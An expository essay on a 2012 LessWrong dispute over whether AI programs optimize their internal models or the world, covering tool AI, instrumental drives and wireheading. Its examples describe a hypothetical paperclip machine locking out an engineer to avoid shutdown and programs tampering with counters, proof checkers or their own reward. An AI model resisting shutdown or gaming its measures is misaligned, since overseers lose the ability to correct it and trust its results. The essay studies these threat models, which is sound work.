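# private_messaging's argument that AI systems optimize a model, not the world

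## Paperclip maximizers and tool AI: the dispute of 2012

In 2012 and 2013, a pseudonymous commenter called private_messaging argued on LessWrong, a discussion website about reasoning and artificial intelligence (AI), that a well-known fear about AI rests on a mistake about what AI programs do. The fear is that a powerful enough program with a badly chosen goal would remake the world to achieve it and stop anyone from switching it off. private_messaging answered that real programs look for the highest value of a mathematical function on an internal model, which is different from pursuing a goal in the outside world. The commenter was a critic of the Singularity Institute, an organization that worked on this danger, and other users identified private_messaging as an earlier poster called Dmytry.

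Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded the Institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013 and appears under that name in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). Another critic, Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, summarized the Institute's views in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). On his account, the Institute held that there is some chance that within 20 to 100 years someone will build a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. It will probably have a utility function and try to maximize it, and humans will be too weak to prevent this. Since the things people value are a tiny part of what is possible, a utility function designed without great care will almost certainly leave them out, and the result will be roughly the end of humanity. The Institute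 called a function that avoids this "Friendly".

### The paperclip maximizer

A utility function comes from economics. It takes an outcome and returns a number that stands for how desirable the outcome is. A program that uses one also needs a world model, an internal description of some part of the world from which it can predict what an action would lead to, and a solver, the part that searches for the action with the best score. For each action *a* the score is the expected utility:

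EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, the world model supplies the probability P of each outcome if the program takes action *a*, and U is the utility function. EU is the solver's objective function, the general name for any formula that scores candidate answers. A system that carries out the highest-scoring action without a person's approval is an agent. Much of what follows depends on what U takes as input. The formula looks the same whether *o* is a state of the world or a state of the program's model of it.

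The paperclip maximizer is the standard example. LessWrong defines it as an agent that takes whatever action it believes will lead to the most paperclips. Its utility is proportional to the number of paperclips multiplied by the time each one lasts, over the whole life of the universe. One commenter on the site used a plainer version for people who insisted that a really intelligent machine would know right from wrong. The commenter suggested dropping the word "intelligence" and imagining a machine that examines every action and mechanically picks the one that leads to the most paperclips. With enough computing power and knowledge of the world, it might find a way to turn everything into a paperclip factory. It would resist interference, since its goal doesn't include people.

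The plain version has one advantage, which is that nobody has to settle what intelligence means. But it also assumes a lot. Another participant in the same discussion complained that the commenter had asserted that humanity could one day build such a machine, when that was what needed to be shown.

If we assume such a machine exists, its hostility follows in very few steps. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro worked them out for a chess-playing robot in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture from March 2008. He reasoned that a robot that is switched off plays no more chess. Its utility function scores that outcome very low, so the robot will act to prevent it, even if nobody has programmed it to fear death. Suppose a paperclip machine expects to make 1,000 paperclips a day, and locking the door against an engineer who has come to switch it off gives it a one-in-ten chance of running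 for another year. Locking the door is worth 36,500 expected paperclips, and letting the engineer in is worth none. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro reported that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble explaining the argument to friends.

The same reasoning applies to resources. Space, time, matter and free energy help with almost any goal, and a utility function that counts only chess games or paperclips assigns no penalty to taking them from others. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) called such behaviors "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted."

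The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the argument more carefully in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), splitting it into two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what it ultimately aims at, so great intelligence does not guarantee decent aims. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain intermediate goals raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These intermediate goals include acquiring resources and, for any agent whose final goal extends into the future, survival.

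Modest goals don't obviously help. Bostrom considered an agent that has to make only 32 paperclips. After making them, it could still raise its expected utility a little by checking that there are 32 and that each meets the specification, checking again, and gathering resources for further checks. It would continue as long as checking had no downside for the agent and no other action scored higher.

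Bostrom also allowed that agents competing with others of similar power may not find expansion worthwhile, and that an agent that cannot easily get resources may not pursue them. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests the kind of urge people feel, and nobody would say that a person has a drive to fill out a tax return. The orthogonality thesis concerns what is logically possible, and in a footnote he warned that giving a superintelligent agent a particular goal might be hard in practice. Yet he thought it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as maximizing paperclips, than one with humanlike values. He gave little argument for this claim, which private_messaging's position directly contradicts.

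Omohundro expected an advanced AI to have a utility function because of a theorem from economics. Under this theorem, an agent that does not behave as if it maximizes expected utility is open to exploitation. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will pay to drive in circles. Omohundro argued that a system able to inspect and rewrite itself would find and remove such weaknesses, and would end up close to the rational agent described in textbooks. Bostrom was less sure, because an agent that never expects to meet anyone who would exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them and saves the effort of fixing them.

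Omohundro saw another difficulty, which is close to the center of the later argument. A chess robot will have a register in its memory that counts the games it has won. If its utility function is to maximize the number in that register, the robot doesn't need to play chess, because it can just increase the number. This is called wireheading, after laboratory rats that pressed a lever wired to their pleasure centers and ignored food. Omohundro's remedy was to write a utility function that scores what people actually want, which is games won, and ignores the number in the register, but he did not explain how a programmer would do that.

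### Karnofsky's Objection 2

Karnofsky published his post on May 11, 2012, to explain why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the Institute to donors. His second objection was that the Institute had ignored a distinction between tools and agents. LessWrong's *Tool AI* credits him with the term "tool AI", which means AI that computes and displays answers for a person to use but does not act on them itself.

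His example was Google Maps. The program scores several routes on things like distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The user can change the settings or ignore the route. Nothing would lead the program to trick the user into taking it, because no part of the program works toward that outcome. One could fit a utility function to its behavior, as one could to any behavior, but no such function drives it, and it has no overarching "want".

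Karnofsky described an agent and a tool as two sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating the action A that would maximize some parameter P, given a fixed set of data D. An agent then executes A. A tool instead summarizes the calculation for a person, including the likely intermediate results and other actions that scored well. Wherever programmers can separate calculating from executing, they can build a tool, and he believed they can do so in nearly all modern software. IBM's Watson answered aloud on the televised quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have displayed its top candidate answers with a score beside each.

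This proposal differed from the "Oracle AI" that the Institute had sometimes discussed. Karnofsky took an oracle to be either an agent with its own aims that people try to keep in a box, or an agent whose utility function makes it want to be helpful. A tool in his sense has no aims. It may misunderstand a question and rank the wrong answer first, but there is "no reason to expect intentional trickery" when it displays the result.

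He thought tools should be the default picture of advanced AI, since practically all existing software can run that way. He believed the Institute had assumed the opposite without arguing for it. He pointed out that Omohundro's paper defines an artificial intelligence as a system with goals that it pursues by acting in the world, so the definition already assumes that AI will behave like an agent. This seems a fair criticism. The steps from utility function to resisting shutdown are sound enough for an agent, but they can't show that anyone will build one. Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, read a draft and conceded that the Institute had not answered the point about tools in clear argumentative writing.

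Karnofsky also answered the objection that a tool must collect data, which is already a kind of action. He said the tool works on the data it has. If more data would help, it can display a recommendation to collect it, and a person can decide.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered on June 12, 2012. He allowed that tool AI might turn out to be the best idea, but argued that it would be about as hard to get right as an agent and would need the same specialists.

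Yudkowsky worked from a sketch of a program that Karnofsky had written in an earlier conversation with Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the Institute. The program turns the user's request into a utility function, uses its data to predict the outcome of every possible action, scores each outcome, and reports the action with the best score. Yudkowsky said nobody knew how to write four parts of it: one that works out what the user wants, a world model good enough to predict what actions lead to, a planner that finds good actions without trying them all, and a way of explaining the result.

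The planner is harder than it looks because no program can go through every action. Even a route finder has to use shortcuts, and some of the faster methods guarantee only a route within a known factor of the best. With Rubik's Cube, where anyone can check exactly what a sequence of moves does, researchers needed about 15 years to prove that some position takes at least 20 moves, and about 15 more to produce a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. For open-ended problems the answer will depend on what the search happens to find easy to invent as well as on the scoring. (The plain version of the paperclip machine, which also examines every action in turn, has the same problem.)

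Yudkowsky thought the danger lay in the part about the user. A program that only answers questions still needs a predictive model of the world, and to serve a user it has to locate that person in the model and represent what they want. The instruction "Describe the consequences to the user" is easy to write in English, but in mathematics it becomes something like choosing, from all possible explanations, the one that will bring the user's beliefs closest to the facts. A program that does this is no longer much like a map, because it selects its words by their predicted effect on a reader.

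He borrowed an example from a LessWrong commenter in which a patient asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that there is no way and that the patient will certainly die soon. In despair, the patient commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. If the designers instead score the program on how well things turn out, it may say something false that leads to a good result.

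One commenter objected that the program had told the patient the disease would not go away, which was wrong by its own standard. Another thought that a tool would normally work out its answer and then present it, without searching over the effects of the presentation. That seems right as far as Karnofsky's two steps go. The suicide example needs a program that scores its own report by what the reader will do next, and somebody would have to build it that way, on purpose or by carelessness. The difficulty with prediction is harder to avoid. A user in the thread *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* noted that the sketch doesn't specify whether the program predicts what happens if people carry out an action or what happens if this program recommends it. The designer has to choose between them because the two predictions can differ.

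The last of the four parts was explanation. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could recommend a pawn move, but its reason was a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a program proposes a DNA sequence whose protein would cure cancer, people may be unable to check that the protein folds as predicted, in which case the human approval that is supposed to make a tool safe rests on trust.

Yudkowsky also disputed that software naturally takes the form of advice. Computers reallocate memory and cars apply stability control without waiting for a person's approval. He answered the charge of neglect by saying that tool AI had not been the obvious answer for AI pioneers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky either.

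Karnofsky maintained his position in the comments, writing that ordinary software deals with such problems all the time. Google Maps, for example, works from limited inputs and does not think as its users do, yet they can still understand what it displays. Yudkowsky answered that Google Maps is far less complex than a human brain, and that the comparison could not support Karnofsky's argument.

Yudkowsky addressed all of this to Karnofsky. private_messaging had already made a separate case by the middle of May 2012, in a post called "Practical tools and agents". Karnofsky had accepted that a program could calculate which action maximizes a parameter P, and argued that tools are safe because of what happens after the calculation. private_messaging's objection concerns the calculation itself and what P can be a function of.

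## The argument step by step

private_messaging published the post on May 12, 2012, the day after Karnofsky's, and it begins with how existing AI programs choose what to do. Someone gives the program a mathematical function f(x). A solver then looks for the x with the highest value of f, or the lowest if f measures a cost. Usually x is a list of numbers describing an action, and f has two parts:

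f(x) = h(g(x))

The function g is a simulation that takes the action x and returns the state of the simulated world at some later time. The function h takes that state and returns a number for how good it is. Together they form a simpler version of the expected-utility formula, with a single predicted outcome instead of many weighted by probability. Since h takes the place of U, this version also shows that the input to U is a state of the simulation.

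### The cannon and the car

The simplest case in the post is a cannon in a vacuum. Here x is the elevation of the barrel, and the solver has to find the elevation at which the ball lands closest to the target. Suppose the ball leaves at 100 meters per second and the target is 800 meters away on level ground. For an elevation θ, the simulation returns the landing distance in meters:

g(θ) = 100² × sin(2θ) / 9.81

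The function h returns the gap between that distance and 800 meters, and the solver tries to make the gap as small as possible. It doesn't even have to search, because the equation has an exact solution. The gap is zero when sin(2θ) is about 0.785, which gives an elevation of about 25.9 degrees. (A steep shot at about 64.1 degrees scores just as well.)

A gunner who fires at 25.9 degrees outdoors will miss, because air slows the ball, which might land at 700 meters. The solver has still found the exact minimum of its function, which is zero. The program can't detect the miss because it contains a formula for a ball in a vacuum and no information about where the real one landed. Improving the shot would require a better g, since a more powerful solver would give the same answer.

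For harder problems, solvers typically try many candidate answers and improve the promising ones step by step. private_messaging's example is a self-driving car, where x is a path and f combines the path's risk, discomfort and time in a driving simulator. Suppose f adds one point for each second, five for each hard stop and ten for each 0.1 percent chance of a collision. A path that takes 60 seconds, with no hard stops and a 0.1 percent chance of a collision, scores 70. A path that takes 50 seconds, with two hard stops and a 0.2 percent chance of a collision, scores 80. A lower score is better, so the solver returns the slower path.

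The simulator works with cars and roads instead of atoms. In the discussion of their earlier post *Tool for maximizing paperclips vs a paperclip* (2012), private_messaging explained why. In a detailed physical simulation, the car is made of atoms like everything else, and a comfortable path becomes very hard to define. The designer picks a simplified world partly because the goal is easy to define there.

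To build a car that drives, engineers add sensors, a part that keeps the model up to date, and motors that carry out the plan, but the solver still does the same thing as before.

private_messaging allowed that a solver could be far better than any person at finding maxima, and general enough to help build the models it works on, but it would still be finding solutions to mathematical problems. In the comments, private_messaging added that a solver does not look for the maximum to satisfy some further desire. If it did, that desire would need a solver of its own, and so on forever. private_messaging thought people miss this because the human brain has a faculty for predicting other animals and applies it to software. A solver, a function and a model may together behave rather like an animal that wants something, but the solver alone does not work that way.

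One reader objected that "want" has a clear meaning for a program built around a utility function, since the program wants whatever the function scores highly. A general AI would need a much more complicated function than a driving robot, but the reader thought this only showed how much work remained. Not yet knowing how to do something is common in research, and the objection is a good one about the word "want", but it leaves open whether the function scores the world or the program's model of it.

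### Two meanings of utility

private_messaging took up that question in a comment that separated two things called utility. "UtilityA" is the utility that economists use to try to predict what people will do (inaccurately, the comment adds). "UtilityB" is the function inside a program, which takes in a description of the world and "only refers to real world items if you read stuff into it".

When an economist says that a family values a house, the economist means the building itself, but a program's function takes a set of numbers, one of which the programmer may have labeled "paperclips". If the programmer changes only that label, to "teapots", the program will choose the same actions. The comment concludes that today's AI programs, whether tools or agents, do not maximize utilityA, and that nobody knows how to make one that does. Maximizing utilityB hard enough leads to tampering with the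 function's inputs, which is the wireheading that worried Omohundro.

*Tool for maximizing paperclips vs a paperclip maximizer* applies the distinction to the standard example. A tool for maximizing paperclips would have a world model containing a paperclip counter, and its solver would maximize the counter's output. Even if engineers connected the tool to sensors and motors so that it acted without a person in between, it would still maximize the counter. The paperclip maximizer that LessWrong users discuss, by contrast, "truly loves the real world paperclips" and would try to improve its understanding of the world to learn whether its efforts were working. private_messaging called this extra property "real world intentionality".

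The commenter thought English obscures the difference. The phrase "maximize paperclips" is about paperclips, and it takes extra effort to describe a program that maximizes a number in a simulation. As a result, people conflate two unsolved problems, general problem solving and giving a program a goal that concerns real things. private_messaging argued that many properties that are hard to leave out of an English description of AI, such as a desire to make its own predictions come true, are also very hard to put into a program.

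private_messaging had made an earlier version of the argument as Dmytry, in an exchange with a LessWrong user called TheOtherDave. TheOtherDave had used the word "optimizer" for a process that changes its environment to achieve a predetermined result more effectively. Dmytry replied that this assumed the conclusion, since it described a frightening AI and very little else. Programs that design circuits or aircraft wings do not work on their environment at all. Even humanity has no predetermined result that it has been working toward since ancient Egypt.

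Dmytry preferred to define intelligence as the ability to solve problems, which means choosing a course of action from a huge number of possibilities by some criterion. Such a system could have very little effect on its surroundings. Suppose two programs have the same goal, which includes leaving things as they are. The one on the faster computer is more capable because it can examine more plans, and it may find one that achieves the goal with less disturbance to the world. Dmytry said that people who want to call an intelligent program an optimizer should state what it optimizes, "which is something within themselves, not outside".

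TheOtherDave reasonably answered that the phrase was never meant to define intelligence and that many optimizers are harmless. TheOtherDave eventually left the conversation, while Dmytry kept explaining. Dmytry's complaint applies better to Omohundro's definition of AI, which Karnofsky also criticized.

### A cancer cure and a paperclip simulator

In a later post, *Using computers to find a cure*, private_messaging described how people might realistically use AI against cancer. They would start with a powerful, widely applicable optimization algorithm. Typing "cure cancer" into it would produce an error message, because the algorithm has no goal and no domain, the set of inputs on which someone could define a goal.

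So the researchers first build a model of the biochemistry of human cells and cancer cells. It has to be crude, because a great deal goes on in a cell and computing power is limited. Then they write a formula for the score, such as:

score = (fraction of model cancer cells strongly disrupted) × (fraction of model healthy cells not strongly disrupted)

Here, x is the set of chemicals they introduce into the model. A drug that disrupts 95 percent of the cancer cells and spares 90 percent of the healthy ones scores 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.86. A poison that destroys every cell scores 1 × 0, and salt water that does nothing scores 0 × 1, so both score zero. Curing cancer by killing the patient, a common example in discussions of badly worded wishes, therefore gets the lowest possible score.

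That result depends on somebody having thought of the second factor, without which the poison would score a perfect 1. The model can also leave out things that matter. If it contains no liver, a drug that destroys the liver won't score any lower for it. private_messaging accepted that such software can produce unexpected results, and argued only that stories about genies don't help predict them. The likely failure is a bad drug, which a laboratory can test before anyone takes it. The commenter thought the *Terminator* films came closer to a real danger, because the AI's problem domain in them explicitly included the world's nuclear arsenal.

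The optimization algorithm could also help build the cell model by searching for the best settings of a chemistry program. In that case, the designers would have to include the computation needed to run the model in the score. They could restrict the search to models that a person can draw and inspect.

Another user doubted that an optimizer could find a cure at all, arguing that nobody has a list of good candidates and that inventing them is the difficult part. If researchers search too narrow a set, it won't contain the cure, and if they search too wide a set, they will never find it. private_messaging replied that generating plausible hypotheses is also an optimization problem. Evolution, a messy optimizer, has reduced the cancer rate per cell in whales to a tiny fraction of the human rate. This reply doesn't solve the problem of search size, which resembles Yudkowsky's point about planners.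 But that problem concerns how well such a tool would work, and private_messaging could be right about what the tool maximizes even if the problem remains.

Another reader thought the talk of wishes missed the point. As this reader understood the paperclip scenario, the AI gets its goal from a programmer's code, not from an order in English. The programmer writes a careless formal definition of paperclip maximization, believes it is safe, and builds it into the AI.

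private_messaging answered by describing how a programmer would normally write that definition. The programmer would take a rough simulator of Newtonian physics and materials, and define a function that counts the paperclips in it. An easy definition of a paperclip is a piece of wire bent into a certain shape. An easy definition of wire is an abstract object with fixed properties, in endless supply from a black box. The optimization software then looks for the actions that turn simulated wire into simulated paperclips with the least electricity and expensive machinery, and a viewer lets people watch the result.

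A solver working on this problem has no use for the iron in a city, because wire in the simulator is free and unlimited. It also can't gain by resisting an engineer, since the simulator contains no engineers. Bostrom had thought a simple goal such as making paperclips would be easier to give an AI than humanlike values. private_messaging's example suggests that the goal is simple to program because the programmer has replaced the world with a much simpler model.

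### Three claims

The argument combines three claims that need different kinds of support. One is that existing software solvers maximize functions of models. The cannon, the car and the drug search all work this way, and the description seems right for programs that plan by simulation, but it doesn't cover everything engineers build. A commenter on *Tool for maximizing paperclips vs a paperclip* gave the example of the Roomba, a robot vacuum that gets the floor cleaner mostly by reacting to collisions, ledges and dirty patches of carpet. The commenter said that it has no variable for how clean the room is, so it can't be wrong about that, though another user pointed out that it does estimate the room's size.

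A much stronger claim is that a goal about the world itself is very hard or impossible to specify. private_messaging's confidence in this varied. The post on solvers says that a formal definition of such a goal may not exist, and that implementing one would seem to require a major breakthrough in the philosophy of mind. The comment on utilityA says that it is probably logically impossible for an agent that is part of the world to maximize such a goal, or that doing so would at the very least require major advances in philosophy.

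The remaining claim is that AI can meet people's needs without having a goal about the real world. If a solver and a crude model can find drugs, manufacturing methods and better algorithms, the paperclip scenario has little bearing on useful AI. private_messaging expected defenders of the scenario to reply that a program without such goals would not be powerful enough, and asked what it was supposed to be powerful enough for. The fact that no known form of space propulsion is powerful enough to exceed the speed of light is no reason to expect faster-than-light travel.

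private_messaging used these claims to defend Karnofsky, and presented the post on solvers as an explanation of a technical distinction in his objection. Karnofsky's case for tools rested on what happens after the calculation, and private_messaging added a reason to think the calculation is harmless in itself. Whether to apply the answer is a separate decision, and a solver that nobody has connected to anything behaves like a tool in a box, "not like a caged animal". It has no aim that the box frustrates. This supports Karnofsky's view that a tool would have no reason to trick its user, at least where the user is not part of the model.

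The commenter dismissed the reply that nobody can define the difference between tools and agents. Suppose someone warns that a threaded fastener will split a piece of brittle wood, and a carpenter suggests drilling a hole and using a bolt instead of a screw. Saying that nobody can define the difference between a bolt and a screw would not answer the carpenter's suggestion.

The word "tool" caused confusion. Karnofsky uses it for a system that displays its answers to a person, while private_messaging uses it for one that may run motors by itself, which Karnofsky would call an agent. One reader suggested "daemon", a system administrator's word for a program that runs without a user's intervention, and private_messaging agreed that the discussion needed another term.

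This wider use of "tool" exposes a gap in the argument. Solvers maximize functions of models, but that does not show that a goal about the world is impossible to specify. Engineers might tie a model to the world so closely that a goal defined on the model also serves as a goal for the world. private_messaging repeatedly observes that nobody knows how to do this, which is evidence that it is difficult, but showing that it is impossible would take a separate argument. Even a proof of impossibility would not show that programs are safe, because a program can do harm without any goal about the world. The self-driving car's program plans on a model but moves a real car. If its simulator contains no cyclists, the solver may return a path that hits one.

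The same holds for the paperclip machine that locks its door against an engineer. Suppose its model includes the engineer, the door and the off switch. For each action, g predicts what will happen and h reads the simulated paperclip counter. Locking the door leads to a higher count than letting the engineer in, so the solver prefers it. If someone has connected the program to the lock, the real door locks, even though the function refers only to the simulated counter. private_messaging's own paperclip program avoids this because its designers left the engineer out of the simulator and sent the program's answer to a viewer, but other designers could choose differently.

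## Can a program's goal refer to the world outside its model?

private_messaging doubted that anyone could give a program a goal about the world itself, and expected a strong maximizer to wirehead instead of making paperclips. Writing as Dmytry, the commenter had spelled this out in an earlier LessWrong exchange. Suppose the goal is a test in the program's memory that returns either true or false. An action can make it return true by bringing about whatever the test describes, by rewriting the test, or by changing the data that the test reads. Filling the universe with paperclips takes far more work than changing a few bytes. People may regard the change as cheating, but Dmytry said it "really is the best solution to the goal you have given to it", and the program will discard it only if somebody has found a way to rule it out.

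Dmytry's example came from the Game of Life, a simulated world where cells on a grid change by fixed rules and small patterns called gliders travel across the grid. A program running on a computer inside that world proves that launching a glider from a certain spot will make the program's goal come true. It launches the glider, which flies into the part of the computer that stores the goal's definition and changes that definition.

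### Scoring the clips or the reading

Other users answered that the program would never choose that glider. One compared it to a program that looks for a whole number that satisfies an equation. Printing some number might set off events that alter the equation so that the number fits, but the program would skip that number because it doesn't satisfy the original equation. Another user pointed out that a world model can represent an event separately from the program's record of it, and that the goal can be about the event.

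Suppose the program's world model of a paperclip factory covers the machines, the wire and an electronic counter at the end of the production line. Plan A runs the machines, which make 1,000 clips, and the counter reads 1,000. Plan B makes no clips but rewires the counter to read 1,000,000. The model predicts both outcomes correctly. Plan B wins by 1,000,000 to 1,000 if the scoring function h takes the predicted reading, but plan A wins by 1,000 to 0 if h takes the predicted number of clips. In both cases the solver and the model are the same, and h takes only a state of the model as input.

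private_messaging was right that the function refers only to the model, but that doesn't lead to tampering, which comes from scoring the wrong part of the model. A plan to rewrite h wouldn't score well either, because the program evaluates the plan with its current h, which gives zero to a future with a new h and no clips.

Several researchers were working on the same problem at the time. Daniel Dewey argued in *Learning What to Value* (2011) that reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a reward signal, can only produce agents whose goal is to maximize expected reward, and that this goal does not match what people want. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent replace its observations with any it chooses. If the maximum reward is 1, an agent that uses the box can expect at least P, the probability it assigns to the box being real. An agent that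 doesn't use the box can expect at most r × P + (1 − P), where r is the average reward for doing the actual task. If r is 0.6 and P is 0.9, the agent can expect at least 0.9 with the box and at most 0.64 without it. The agent can increase P by exploring, so it will eventually use the box.

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed a way out. The journal had accepted his paper in April 2012, a few weeks before private_messaging's post on solvers. His agent first finds the model *q* that best explains its history of actions and observations. It then scores the hidden states *z* that the model infers:

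utility(history) = Σ P(*z* | history, *q*) × u(history, *z*)

In his example, the world has three on-off variables that follow a fixed pattern, except that one of them has a 1 percent chance of flipping at each step. The agent observes two of the variables and scores a point each time it sets a switch to match the third. It can also overwrite its observations, which amounts to a delusion box. But then it could only guess the third variable and would be right half the time, compared with 99 percent if it left the observations alone. It therefore leaves them alone to score more points.

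Hibbard acknowledged that he had shown this by example and had not proved it for a broad class of agents. The result also depends on the random flips, because in a perfectly predictable world, an agent that had learned the model would lose nothing by blinding itself.

The Singularity Institute had this kind of design in mind. In a footnote to *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) wrote that by an advanced AI's goal system they meant a future design with a utility function that "encodes value for states of affairs", citing Dewey and Hibbard, rather than the reinforcement learners of the time, which might wirehead. They suggested that a reward maximizer might never become superintelligent, since it does not model itself and so can't protect or improve its own hardware. private_messaging's prediction therefore concerned a design that the Institute had already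 set aside. Still, the footnote only names the alternative, and two toy examples are far from a machine that values states of affairs.

Later work gave private_messaging's argument some support. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter showed that scoring states does not guarantee that an agent won't wirehead. If the state includes the agent's delusion and the function scores the reward the deluded agent receives, the highest-scoring state is one where the delusion fixes the reward at 1. This is the same problem as plan B, except that the counter is inside the agent. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, surveyed the literature in 2013 and concluded that wireheading remained an unsolved problem for self-improving optimizers above a certain capacity, although many people believed that such machines would choose not to do it.

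A program that tampers with its counter would not be safe either. If it predicts that the counter will read 1,000,000 until an engineer repairs it, it has a reason to keep the engineer away, just as the clip-making version does.

### Finding the clips in a learned model

The factory example assumed that somebody could identify which part of the model represents the clips. That is easy in private_messaging's paperclip simulator, where the programmer wrote the variable that counts them. But a program able to take over the world would have to learn most of its model from experience, and the parts it learned wouldn't be labeled with what they represent.

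Hibbard's answer was to give the agent specifications, such as descriptions, pictures or recordings, and have it look for matching structures in its learned model. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard 2015) gives the example of a utility function that returns 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent has to find both John Smith and his health in its model. If a specification matches nothing, or several things, the agent doesn't work as its designers intended. A designer who knows nothing about the environment can't write a specification.

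Hibbard agreed with private_messaging on the literal question. He wrote that a utility function would ideally be defined on the state of the environment, but cannot be, because agents have no direct access to that state. They can only use a model, and mistakes in the model become mistakes in the goal. For example, an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot itself in the head while trying to dry its hair.

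AIXI is Hutter's idealized agent, which considers every program that could have produced its observations and gives more weight to shorter ones. No real computer could run it. The LessWrong post *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* replaces AIXI's reward with a function U that takes as input the program the world runs on and the agent's actions. The post says this removes the danger of wireheading, and that U only has to compute everything that happens and evaluate how desirable it is. Writing the function as a single symbol hides how hard that evaluation is. To value paperclips, for example, U would have to recognize them in any program that could describe a universe, including ones written in terms of atoms, quantum fields or something nobody has thought of.

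Yudkowsky said much the same to Karnofsky in 2012. He wrote that AIXI can maximize anything computed from its sense data, but that nobody can get it to optimize a quality of the external universe. He called it an unsolved problem to specify a program that would try to make gliders in a Game of Life universe, given unlimited computing power but no advance knowledge of how its model would represent that universe. He and private_messaging were closer on this than the tone of their exchanges suggests. Both thought nobody knew how to write such a program, but Yudkowsky expected that someone could work it out, while private_messaging suspected it might be logically impossible.

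If the function scores what the agent sees, the agent loses points whenever it looks away from its paperclips, even to make more. If the function scores the agent's internal description of the world, it may stop working when the agent learns something that changes how it describes things. Programmers can avoid both problems in chess, where the rules define what a position is and what counts as winning.

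For the open world, the practical method is to train a recognizer on examples, but a strong planner will find the recognizer's mistakes. Suppose the recognizer overrates one plan in a million, giving a score of 1,000,000 to a plan that makes no clips, while the best plan that does make clips scores 1,000. A planner that examines 1,000 plans has about a 0.1 percent chance of finding an overrated one, but a planner that examines 10 million will find about ten and pick one of them. Engineers who combine planners with learned reward models already run into this problem. The arithmetic doesn't show whether the outcome is more likely to be a machine that does strange and useless things, which would support private_messaging's case, or one that competently pursues something nobody intended.

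Even a goal that is easy to define can go wrong in this way. In the comments on *Using computers to find a cure*, a user proposed telling an AI to find a proof of some theorem, using resources from the outside world if necessary. Mathematicians can say exactly what a proof is, so this goal seemed simple to write down even though it involved the outside world. private_messaging replied that the easy way to program it is to put a proof checker in the world model and aim for the output "proof valid", and then the obvious solution is to interfere with the checker. A designer could require a valid proof instead of a checker's approval, but a planner favors plans whose results it can predict. The program can easily predict what will happen if it breaks the checker, but it can't predict what proof a new bank of computers will find without doing much of the work itself.

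Dmytry also argued that many different states of the world produce the same state of a model, and no function of the model can tell them apart. If a perfect fake and a real paperclip look the same in the model, they get the same score. This is true, and better sensors can reduce the problem but never remove it, but people have the same limitation. Hibbard believes that his dogs are resting in the kitchen because he can't hear them. He could be wrong, yet most of us would say that he cares about the dogs and not about his idea of them. private_messaging accepted that human intelligence doesn't seem to maximize a goal about the real world either. If people can build cities and fight wars despite this limitation, we can't infer much from it about how much a program could change the world.

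Dmytry conceded something similar in the Game of Life exchange. A narrow program could design a virus in a simulation of human biology and the public-health response, and someone could connect the program to a laboratory that makes the virus and mails it out. The program would have no reason to wirehead, since its simulation need not contain the program itself. Dmytry agreed that it could kill everyone, but said this was not the danger people had in mind when they talked about general AI.

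### Predictions that come true

A related dispute arose under "Practical tools and agents". One reader raised what they called a standard point about oracles, that an oracle can be right without predicting well if it can change the world to fit its answers. The reader wanted private_messaging to show that tools don't create this feedback. private_messaging called the idea nonsense not worth addressing, arguing that a prediction program finds a function that fits a sequence without fitting the noise, and that nobody has programmed it to want to be right.

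This is correct for a program fitted to fixed records, and Hibbard gives a short proof for a similar case. His model-building agent looks for the model that best explains a completed history. Reporting a false model can't change that history, so it can't improve the fit. The agent also makes no predictions about the effects of its report.

The case changes when a program's outputs affect the data that people later use to judge it. Imagine a forecaster that publishes the chance that each of a group of banks will fail. One version gives every bank a 10 percent chance, and one in ten does fail. Its average squared error is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1², or 0.09. Another version gives every bank a 100 percent chance. Depositors panic and withdraw their money, every bank fails, and the error is zero. If the developers keep whichever version was more accurate after publication, they will keep the one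 that causes bank runs. Nobody has given it the goal of being right, and it may not represent depositors.

Retraining on new records can have a similar effect even if nobody compares versions. If a forecast causes a bank run, the records show that the bank failed, and the next version learns to expect failures in such cases. private_messaging was right to reject the idea of an implicit wish, but the reader had asked about feedback, which doesn't require one.

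Ring and Orseau argued that an agent that chooses its actions in order to predict well would use the delusion box, because observations it writes itself are easier to predict than the world. The designers give this agent that goal explicitly, so the example doesn't show that ordinary predictors have it.

### Goals in plain words and reward hacking

In *Using computers to find a cure*, the request "cure cancer" produces a joke error message in which the computer finds no command "cure" and asks whether the user meant "cube", from a package of puzzles, or "curl". The post then says that understanding the request would not be enough. It says an AI would treat a spoken sentence as a sound to be explained through the speaker's larynx and brain, and someone would still have to turn that explanation into a goal.

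The joke is out of date, because people now type requests like this into language models every day and get useful replies. The Argument, an online magazine, described a man who treated his dog's cancer with help from ChatGPT. The program helped him find the right people, machines and techniques, though it did not make the drug or cure the dog. The treatment extended the dog's life. He got this help without anyone first writing a model of canine cells or a formula for the score.

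The same post made another prediction that has held up better. private_messaging thought that a genie that does what you say but not what you mean seems easier to build than one that does what you mean only because it would be less useful and sell for less. private_messaging saw no natural line between the two that an engineer could use. Language models usually interpret "cure my dog" in the ordinary sense, and they learned the literal and intended meanings from the same text.

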